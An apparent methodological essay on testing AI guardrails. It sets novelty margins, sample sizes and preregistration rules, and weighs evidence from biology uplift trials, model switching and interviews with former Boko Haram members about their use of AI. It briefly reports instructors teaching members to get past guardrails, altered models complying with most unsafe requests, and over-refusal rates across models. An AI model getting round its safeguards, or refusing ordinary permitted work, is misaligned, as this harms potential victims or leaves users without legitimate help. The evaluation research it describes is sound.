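*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) applied such a test to whether language models stay accurate when another model challenges their answers, with a margin of 0.05 (5 percentage points). The researchers chose the margin before they knew which models would pass. A model with special training passed because the interval for its change in accuracy, -0.015 to +0.061, was entirely above -0.05. The base model clearly failed, with an interval of -0.288 to -0.135.

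### Choosing the margin

The margin is a value judgment. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes it as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits. A guardrail's benefit is less harm, so a company might accept a larger loss of novelty from a guardrail that prevents severe harm than from one that only prevents rude jokes.

There is no agreed way to turn this judgment into a number. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* finds no consensus even in medicine, although regulators recommend looking at how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo. The equivalent here is how much the unconstrained model improves on people working without AI. If the model raises novelty by 0.3 points, a margin of 0.2 would let the guardrail remove two thirds of that gain. A company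 that wants to keep at least half would need a margin of 0.15. The gain may be small in practice, as it was in Doshi and Hauser's experiment with stories.

The margin also depends on how the raters use the scale. If they give almost every idea a 2, as in the data from Domanti and colleagues, even a guardrail that makes the model dull could pass. To check for this, researchers can add a group that uses a model instructed to suggest only ordinary ideas. If the raters don't score that group's ideas as less novel, their ratings can't establish that the guardrail preserves novelty.

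### Testing both claims together

The full claim has two parts. If H is mean harm on the harmful task, N is mean novelty on the harmless task and m is the margin, the data have to support both of these statements:

H(constrained) - H(unconstrained) < 0

N(constrained) - N(unconstrained) > -m

For harm, the whole 95 percent interval has to be below zero. For novelty, the lower limit has to be above -m.

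Because the claim requires both results, the researchers don't need a stricter significance level for each test. A stricter level is usually needed when passing either test would count as success, since each test adds a chance of a false positive. If the guardrail actually fails to preserve novelty, a false claim requires the novelty test to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the harm test shows.

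Reducing harm is usually the easier part to demonstrate. To detect a reduction of half a standard deviation with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting it), each group needs:

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 people

For novelty, the researchers want to rule out a loss of 0.2 points when the standard deviation is 0.9. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level and the same power, each group needs:

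n = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.81 / 0.04 ≈ 251 people

The novelty test needs four times as many people as the harm test because 0.2 points is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment large enough to detect the reduction in harm would have only about a 35 percent chance of showing that novelty was preserved, even if the guardrail had no effect on novelty.

With 60 people per group, the lower limit is 0.27 points (1.645 × 0.164) below the observed difference. To pass, the constrained group's ideas would therefore have to score at least 0.07 points higher on novelty than the unconstrained group's. With 251 per group, the guardrail could pass even if the constrained group's ideas scored just under 0.07 points lower.

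The figure of 251 applies only if the guardrail causes no loss of novelty. If it lowers novelty by 0.1 points, the true loss is only 0.1 points below the margin, and each group needs about 1,000 people. Each group also needs about 1,000 people if there is no true loss but the margin is halved to 0.1. Singh makes the same point about compressed models, where the required number of test items grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

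If different people do the harmful and harmless tasks, as in the 2 x 2 design, the groups don't have to be the same size. Two groups of 63 for harm and two of 251 for novelty add up to 628 people. But if each test has 80 percent power, the chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. For about an 80 percent chance of passing both, each test needs 90 percent power, which requires 85 people per group for harm and 347 for novelty, or 864 in total.

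### Several ideas from the same person

Most experiments collect several ideas from each person. Those ideas tend to resemble one another, because an inventive person is likely to have several inventive ideas, so five ideas from one person contain less information than one idea from each of five people. The design effect shows how much this increases the variance of the mean. With k ideas per person and a correlation of r between their scores:

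design effect = 1 + (k - 1)r

For five ideas per person and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The researchers therefore need about 550 ideas per group instead of 251, which means about 111 people with five ideas each. Asking for five ideas still saves money, because 111 people are cheaper to recruit than 251. If the researchers recruited only 51 people and analysed their 255 ideas as if they came from 255 people, the confidence interval would be about a third too narrow, because those ideas are equivalent to only about 116 independent ones.

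The same problem affects experiments that use only models. Sending each of 20 prompts to a model 1,000 times produces 20,000 answers, but they provide precise information only about those 20 prompts. Adding prompts would usually be more useful than collecting more answers to each one.

Sending the same prompts to both models reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts lead to more novel ideas whichever model answers, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this variation. If the two models' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the required number of prompts falls by half, from 251 to 126. Singh compared compressed models with their originals, which usually give very similar answers, and found that matching the answers item by item reduced the number of test items needed by a factor of about four.

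Comparing individual prompts can also reveal changes that don't show up in the averages. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and the original had identical accuracy, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. A guardrail might similarly make bakery names less novel and children's stories more novel, leaving average novelty unchanged.

A mixed model can handle several sources of similarity at once. This is a statistical model, not a language model, and a simple version for novelty is:

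score = baseline + guardrail effect + participant + prompt + rater + error

The participant term accounts for some people being more inventive, the prompt term for some tasks producing more novel ideas, and the rater term for some raters being more generous. The researchers then test whether the lower limit for the guardrail effect is above the negative margin. They should also allow the guardrail effect to vary between prompts. Otherwise, a result that depends on one or two unusual prompts may look too certain. With only three or four raters, it's better to estimate each one's generosity separately than to treat them as a sample of all possible raters.

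Grouping answers by model rather than by prompt can make a confidence interval much wider. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models. The 95 percent interval was 14.6 to 30.3 when they allowed for similarity between answers to the same prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 when they allowed for similarity between answers from the same model. They trust the wider interval more because the comparison depends on 18 models, however many answers each one gave. An experiment on a single pair of models can give a precise result for that pair, but more answers won't show whether the guardrail works on other models.

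### Plotting harm against novelty

If researchers test several guardrails, or several strengths of one, they can show the results on a trade-off plot. Each version is a point, with harm on the horizontal axis and novelty on harmless tasks on the vertical axis. A good guardrail moves the point to the left without lowering it. A horizontal line 0.2 points below the unconstrained model's novelty score marks the margin, and error bars show whether a version is clearly above it.

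The Pareto frontier consists of the versions that no other version beats on both measures. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has a similar plot for older open models, with over-refusal in place of novelty. The table shows five of those models.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers to harmful requests | Another of the five is better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
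| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | No |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Yes |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Yes |

A model can be on the frontier and still be a poor choice. DeepSeek-R1-7B is on it because it refused the fewest harmless requests, but it gave harmful answers to almost 30 percent of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only slightly more harmless requests and almost never gave a harmful answer.

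Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two measures (-0.03). This shows that a model doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to be safe. It doesn't show whether making a guardrail stricter would lead a given model to refuse more of them, because the models also differ in training data, size and general ability. Testing that requires measuring the same model at several guardrail strengths.

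### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who choose the margin or the refusal rule after seeing the data can get very different answers. In the revenge example, they could report no loss of novelty, a loss of 0.2 or a loss of 0.92 from the same ideas. Preregistration prevents this because researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data, and readers can compare the final analysis with it.

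The plan should also include small scoring rules. In one test, Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text. Measured accuracy on maths problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same output.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) used a precise refusal rule when it gave personality questionnaires to language models. It treated refused questions as missing and did not fill in scores for them. It calculated a trait score only if the model had answered at least 14 of the 16 questions about that trait, and excluded the whole questionnaire if any trait fell short. In one set of 15 questionnaires, the model refused only 37 of 1,500 questions, but the rule excluded five questionnaires. A pilot can show whether a strict rule would discard too much data.

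The plan for a guardrail experiment should state the main harm measure, the harmless task, the novelty measure, the margin and the reason for that margin. It should define refusal, partial compliance and hedged compliance, with examples, and state which answers enter the novelty comparison. It should also give the sample size, the statistical model and a rule for people who leave early. The researchers can add one or two alternative refusal rules as checks. If the guardrail passes under the main rule but fails under a reasonable alternative, they should report both results prominently.

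The standard deviation of 0.9 is a planning assumption, and a pilot may not estimate it well. The plan can therefore let the researchers check the standard deviation of all the novelty scores partway through, without separating the two groups, and recruit more people if it is larger than expected. If it were 1.1, the novelty test would need about 375 people per group.

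## What ideation results can and cannot say about real attacks

Even if a guardrail passes the tests for both harm and novelty, those tests measure only its effect on ideas. Before an attack can happen, someone has to judge an idea worth pursuing, turn it into a plan, obtain the means and decide to act. A guardrail that reduces harmful ideas prevents attacks only to the extent that these steps depend on the ideas it removed.

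Counting ideas can exaggerate the benefit, because a person who means harm needs only one that works. In an invented example, each harmful idea has a one in five chance of being workable, independently of the others. The chance that a person with n ideas has at least one workable idea is then:

1 - 0.8ⁿ

Suppose each idea has a 20 percent chance of being workable, independently of the others. A person with six ideas then has a 74 percent chance of having at least one workable idea, and a person with three has a 49 percent chance. A guardrail that cuts the number of ideas per person from six to three therefore reduces the share of people with a workable idea by only about a third. If half of all ideas are workable, the share falls even less, from 98 to 88 percent. Researchers should report how many people in each group had no severe idea, as well as the average number of ideas.

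### Whether people with harmful ideas act on them

People who do well on tests of malevolent creativity report slightly more such behaviour in daily life. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* reports correlations between 0.14 and 0.36. Squaring these shows that test scores account for only 2 to 13 percent of the differences in what people report. Some of this overlap may reflect ideas rather than behaviour, because the most widely used questionnaire includes questions about how often people have ideas for punishing others as well as how often they play tricks on them.

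The article also compares scores from the original Graz revenge test with people's reports of their own misconduct, such as crime, drug abuse and bad driving. The total score correlated at 0.11 with misconduct at high school and 0.10 with misconduct in the past month, neither of them significant. People whose ideas were more harmful did report somewhat more general criminality (a correlation of 0.24), but the researchers tested several correlations, so this may be a chance finding. Stealing or selling drugs also needn't involve any originality or wish to hurt someone. A more striking mismatch between scores and behavior is that prison officers outscored inmates on a revenge test, although the inmates were the ones with criminal convictions.

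The theory article also draws on the 2022 article by Hunter and colleagues that described this link as tenuous. They note that violent thoughts, such as stressed parents' intrusive thoughts about their babies, are rarely accompanied by violent acts, and that 70 to 90 percent of creative ideas of any kind never become reality.

Reducing harmful ideas might still help despite these figures, which compare people who have many such ideas with people who have few, whereas a guardrail changes how many ideas the same person has. Having twenty schemes rather than two may not make someone more likely to act, but a person needs at least one to carry out. To test this directly, researchers would have to change people's ideas and then watch what they do, which would be unethical for serious harm. The theory article suggests competitive games and virtual reality as substitutes, although people may be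 readier to hurt an opponent in a game.

### What people say they would do

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they would carry out their ideas. After one revenge test, 18.7 percent of 107 people said they would, as did 7.1 percent of 79 people after another. In the first group, those who said no had scored significantly higher on the test than those who said yes, perhaps because the best performers treated the task as a game.

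Most of the harmful ideas a guardrail experiment collects may come from people who would never use them. With 100 people per group, only about 19 per group would say they might act, even at the higher of the two percentages. Detecting a reduction in harm of half a standard deviation takes 63 such people per group, which would mean recruiting about 337 per group. Comparing only the people who say they might act would also be unfair, because the guardrail may change who says so. It's better to ask everyone and treat the answer as a separate outcome.

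The link isn't much stronger when measured on a finer scale. Nguyen and colleagues (2024), whose work the theory article summarises, had people think of ways to damage a rival university's image and then rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted to carry out their plans. Across three studies, the correlation between this desire and malevolent creativity ranged from -0.10 to 0.29.

In another study, 160 people thought up acts of revenge and then rated how likely each of ten circumstances was to make them carry one out, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the three highest and three lowest average ratings.

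| Circumstance | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The wrongdoer hurt friends or family | 4.11 |
| The wrongdoer shows no remorse | 3.71 |
| Wanting to restore justice | 3.42 |
| Other people are watching | 2.61 |
| Distance from the wrongdoer | 2.54 |
| The situation threatens one's view of the world | 2.43 |

The high ratings don't mean that most people would take revenge, since the volunteers answered a question about when they might act, but the order of the ratings is still informative. The volunteers rated a threat to their view of the world lowest, though one would expect it to matter a good deal in terrorism. They gave the highest rating to a personal grievance against someone who hurt a friend, and many revenge tasks don't include such a grievance.

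People who did better on the revenge test gave slightly higher ratings to acting at a distance (a correlation of 0.21), acting without consequences (0.17) and restoring justice (0.18). More aggressive people gave higher ratings to acting in anger (0.24) or in front of witnesses (0.23). If these ratings predict how people act, the people who have the most ideas are partly a different group from those who act in a rage. A guardrail that affects the first group in an experiment may have little effect on the second. However, these correlations are all small, and the theory article presents the results as preliminary.

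### Choosing an idea and winning support for it

People usually have to choose among several ideas before planning one. According to the theory article, people tend to be poor at picking out their own best ideas, though hardly any research covers harmful ones. This weakness could help prevent harm, but a chatbot could remove it by telling users which of their schemes is most likely to work.

Other people's reactions may matter too. The Graz researchers ran a pilot study with 46 pairs of aggressive acts, each pairing an ordinary act with a more inventive version of it. The 21 participants rated the inventive versions as funnier and their short-term consequences as less severe. They also endorsed the inventive versions more (by 0.56 standard deviations) and were more inclined to share them on social media. Ratings of physical and mental harm didn't differ significantly.

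This is weak evidence because there were only 21 raters, but it suggests one way the novelty of harmful ideas could matter. If people approve more of cruelty when it is inventive, a guardrail that only made harmful ideas more ordinary could still make people less likely to carry them out. The effect would presumably be larger for pranks posted online than for secret plots, which few people know about.

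### What happens to rated ideas in practice

The best evidence on whether ratings of ideas predict results comes from harmless scientific work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for studies of language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether it came from a human or the system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

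Experts had already rated the ideas in an earlier study. The table compares the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after people carried out the ideas.

| Rating | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
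| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 points behind. Their novelty rating also fell by about a point, although one might expect novelty to depend only on the idea.

It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project, none of the final differences were significant. When they counted all 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall rating, but that analysis treats reviews of the same project as independent.

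A similar reversal could happen in a guardrail experiment. Raters might find the unconstrained model's pranks more harmful because they are dramatic, even if most would fail in practice and the constrained model's duller pranks would work. The ratings would then exaggerate the guardrail's benefit. Rating feasibility separately helps only if raters can judge it from a sentence or two, and the experts in this study weren't very good at that. The correlation between ratings before and after was weak in most cases.

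Si and colleagues didn't compare guardrails, and carrying out a research project differs from taking revenge. Their participants could change only the details of the experiments, whereas someone with a grudge can abandon a failing idea and try another. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The model is also old, so a newer model's ideas may hold up better when people carry them out.

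### From written plans to laboratory work

Hunter and Elson suggest that safeguards can prevent attacks from being planned, but testing this requires an experiment in which people plan something. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published such a trial in early 2024. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that public studies with people, including these two, have mostly tested written planning and finding information. Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

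A planning trial covers one more step than an ideation experiment, but it still ends with a document. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle. Some groups don't want to carry out indiscriminate attacks because they depend on local people for recruits and resources and could lose their support. Groups that do want to still face material and organisational barriers. The paper accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but whether attacks follow depends on how hard the other barriers are to overcome.

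Hong and colleagues tested practical work directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to complete five basic biology tasks, which were safe stand-ins for work that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

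The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

The trial had so few successes that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for many more successes. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without them.

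Some of the other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. People with models were also further along at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These comparisons overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

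After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The companies' safety filters were off during the trial, so this estimate gives some idea of how much a filter could prevent, although the models presumably kept their safety training. If models multiply success by 1.42, a perfect filter that returned everyone to the internet alone would reduce success by 1 - 1/1.42, or 30 percent. At the top of the interval the reduction would be 62 percent, and if the ratio is 1 or less the filter would prevent nothing.

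The trial also produced findings that rating only the models' text would have missed, and they help explain why good answers may not lead to success. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn from a video. In the task that needed the most detailed planning, the models often got specifics wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

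Even this trial left out some of the hardest steps. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to avoid attention or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Why newer models need new trials

A result from mid-2025 can't show how much newer models help. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five. Hong and colleagues point out that biology models released since then make fewer of the kinds of errors that held people back in the planning-heavy task. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced systems.

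Progress may remove some obstacles but not others. A model that gets the specifics right would help people who failed because of wrong answers. It would be less help to people who had the right instructions but lacked the manual skill to carry them out, unless better video guidance or automated equipment also made the handwork easier. People may also get better at using chatbots. But a new model's higher test scores don't show that novices will succeed with it, as the forecasts for 2025 illustrate.

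Ideation results can become outdated in the same way. NCITE's prank experiment dates from 2024 or earlier. A newer unconstrained model might suggest more effective pranks, and a newer constrained model might have better guardrails, so the gap between them could widen or narrow. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current versions of both models. The results would be comparable if the new experiment used the same stories and rating scale, and the new raters also scored a sample of the old ideas.

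### Volunteers and attackers

Most people in ideation experiments are students or online volunteers who have no real wish to hurt anyone and no stake in whether their ideas work. Someone planning an attack may be much more persistent after a refusal, or may never ask a chatbot for ideas because they have already chosen a target and method.

The theory article describes research finding that, in extremist organisations, obedience to authority, competition and a sense of necessity made members more willing to carry out harmful ideas, while networks and expertise made them more able to. A volunteer with a grudge against a fictional rival team faces few of these pressures and has little of this support.

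Recruiting people who intend harm would be unsafe and unethical, but researchers can check whether the guardrail's effect is weaker among angrier or more aggressive volunteers. That would be a reason not to apply the average effect to attackers. Finding that the effect is no weaker would be mildly reassuring, though even the most hostile volunteer may be far from someone who plans an attack.

Participants in the prank experiment had five minutes to gather information, so a refusal that delayed someone by thirty seconds would use up a tenth of their time. A person with months to spare would barely notice that delay, so a short session may overestimate the guardrail's effect. It could also underestimate the effect, because a long series of conversations with an unconstrained model gives the user more chances to refine an idea.

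Results from revenge tests are much stronger evidence about everyday harm than about attacks that require money, skill and accomplices. Someone who thinks of a nasty rumour needs only a phone to spread it, and the grievances in these tests resemble ones that people really have. A company that wants less harassment among its users could reasonably use such results, though it would still need to find out how often people act on their ideas.

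### Users who can switch models

Outside an experiment, people can respond to a refusal by switching to a more permissive model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found thousands of altered open models online. The altered models it tested complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8 percent for unaltered models.

How much model switching weakens a guardrail depends on which users switch. In a hypothetical example, 990 of 1,000 users are idly curious and 10 are determined. The guardrail halves the number of harmful ideas among users who stay with the constrained model and has no effect on those who leave.

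| Users | Share who switch | Reduction in harmful ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 990 curious people | 5% | 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% |
| 10 determined people | 80% | 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% |
| All 1,000, if each starts with the same number of ideas | 5.75% | 47.1% |

If all the real danger comes from the ten determined people, the relevant reduction is 10 percent. The average reduction is much higher because nearly everyone is only curious.

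The real shares could be quite different. Finding and running another model takes some effort, and an angry person may calm down before doing it. Guardrails could therefore work fairly well against impulsive harm even if they rarely stop a patient attacker. Experimenters could measure part of this by offering a second assistant after a refusal and recording how many people try it. A mild prank task would make this safe, though switching would be easier than in real life.

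A guardrail may keep a company's product from contributing to harm, and the company may consider this worthwhile even if users switch to another model. A government that wants fewer attacks has to consider every model people can get, including those already on private computers.

### Evidence from real cases

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to make existing methods more efficient rather than produce new ones. CSIS expects terrorist groups to use commercial and open models opportunistically, and expects the effect to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to lead to new types of attack or new weapons.

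The disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. An analysis published by the Hudson Institute distinguishes three kinds of innovation. Tactical innovation includes a different method or location for an attack, operational innovation includes changes to a group's structure or financing, and strategic innovation changes the group's goals or how it pursues them. A group could use familiar weapons and still innovate by reorganising itself. An ideation experiment built on a prank or revenge task mostly captures tactical ideas, so it would miss much of the operational and strategic innovation.

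*God has helped us, and so will AI*, a 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, is the most detailed account of an armed group using AI. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich found that both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviewing past missions. They had adopted it faster and more systematically than earlier analysis suggested.

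In Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, one former commander says that when the fighters came up with new ideas for attacks, they asked AI for tactics to make them work in practice. If attackers typically supply the ideas themselves and use AI for planning, an experiment that counts harmful ideas measures a part of the process where AI matters less.

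Other former members describe gains closer to efficiency. One told Modern Ghana that the group learned from AI to send smaller, better coordinated units. The group also had specialised teams with paid subscriptions that asked the models fighters' questions, and instructors taught members how to get past guardrails. These users were very different from a study volunteer who tries an unfamiliar assistant for five minutes.

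The interviews, however, are weak evidence about AI's effects. Premium Times points out that nobody has independently verified many of the central claims, and that the study includes no platform records or forensic evidence. Juelich herself says the study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. The study records former members' belief that it did, but people who think a chatbot knows everything may credit it with successes that had other causes. The interview dates are also uncertain, since Premium Times says the interviews continued into 2026, while Modern Ghana puts the most recent in mid-2025.

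Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the pilot audit of 27 models, tracks more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They are good evidence that the threat isn't purely hypothetical, but they don't show that AI caused the deaths. Without AI, some of the attackers might have done the same with a search engine, and others might have failed or given up. The count also doesn't show how many plots involved no AI, or how many people dropped a plan after a model refused to help.

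The tracker and the efficiency view are compatible, because a tool that helps with familiar methods would lead to the kind of cases the tracker lists. On present evidence, the efficiency view seems the better guide to how terrorists use AI. Guardrails may still matter, because more efficient attacks with familiar weapons could kill many people, and a guardrail that withheld help with planning might prevent some of those attacks without changing anyone's ideas. To show that a guardrail had prevented an attack, researchers would need to know what the same people would have done without the guardrail, which they can't learn from interviews or a list of cases.

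### Which conclusions an ideation study supports

The table assumes a well-run experiment in which the guardrail reduced harmful ideas and kept the novelty of harmless ones within the margin.

| Conclusion | Does the study support it? | What further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On these tasks, the guardrail reduced harmful ideas among people like the participants | Yes | Repeats with other tasks, to generalise further |
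| The guardrail preserved the novelty of harmless ideas | Yes, for the kind of harmless task it used | Tests on the work that the product's users do |
| Fewer people would want to carry out a harmful idea | Only if it measured intention, and then weakly | Behaviour in games or simulations |
| People would write less effective attack plans | No | A planning trial with both models |
| Fewer people could carry out an attack | No | Practical trials with safe stand-in tasks |
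| The guardrail would hinder a determined attacker | No | Evidence on persistence and on switching to other models |
| The guardrail is useless because attackers can switch | No | The number who switch, and what they get from the other model |
| A newer version of the model would give the same result | No | A repeat with the newer version |
| The guardrail prevents attacks | No | Evidence on real plots, including what would have happened without the guardrail |
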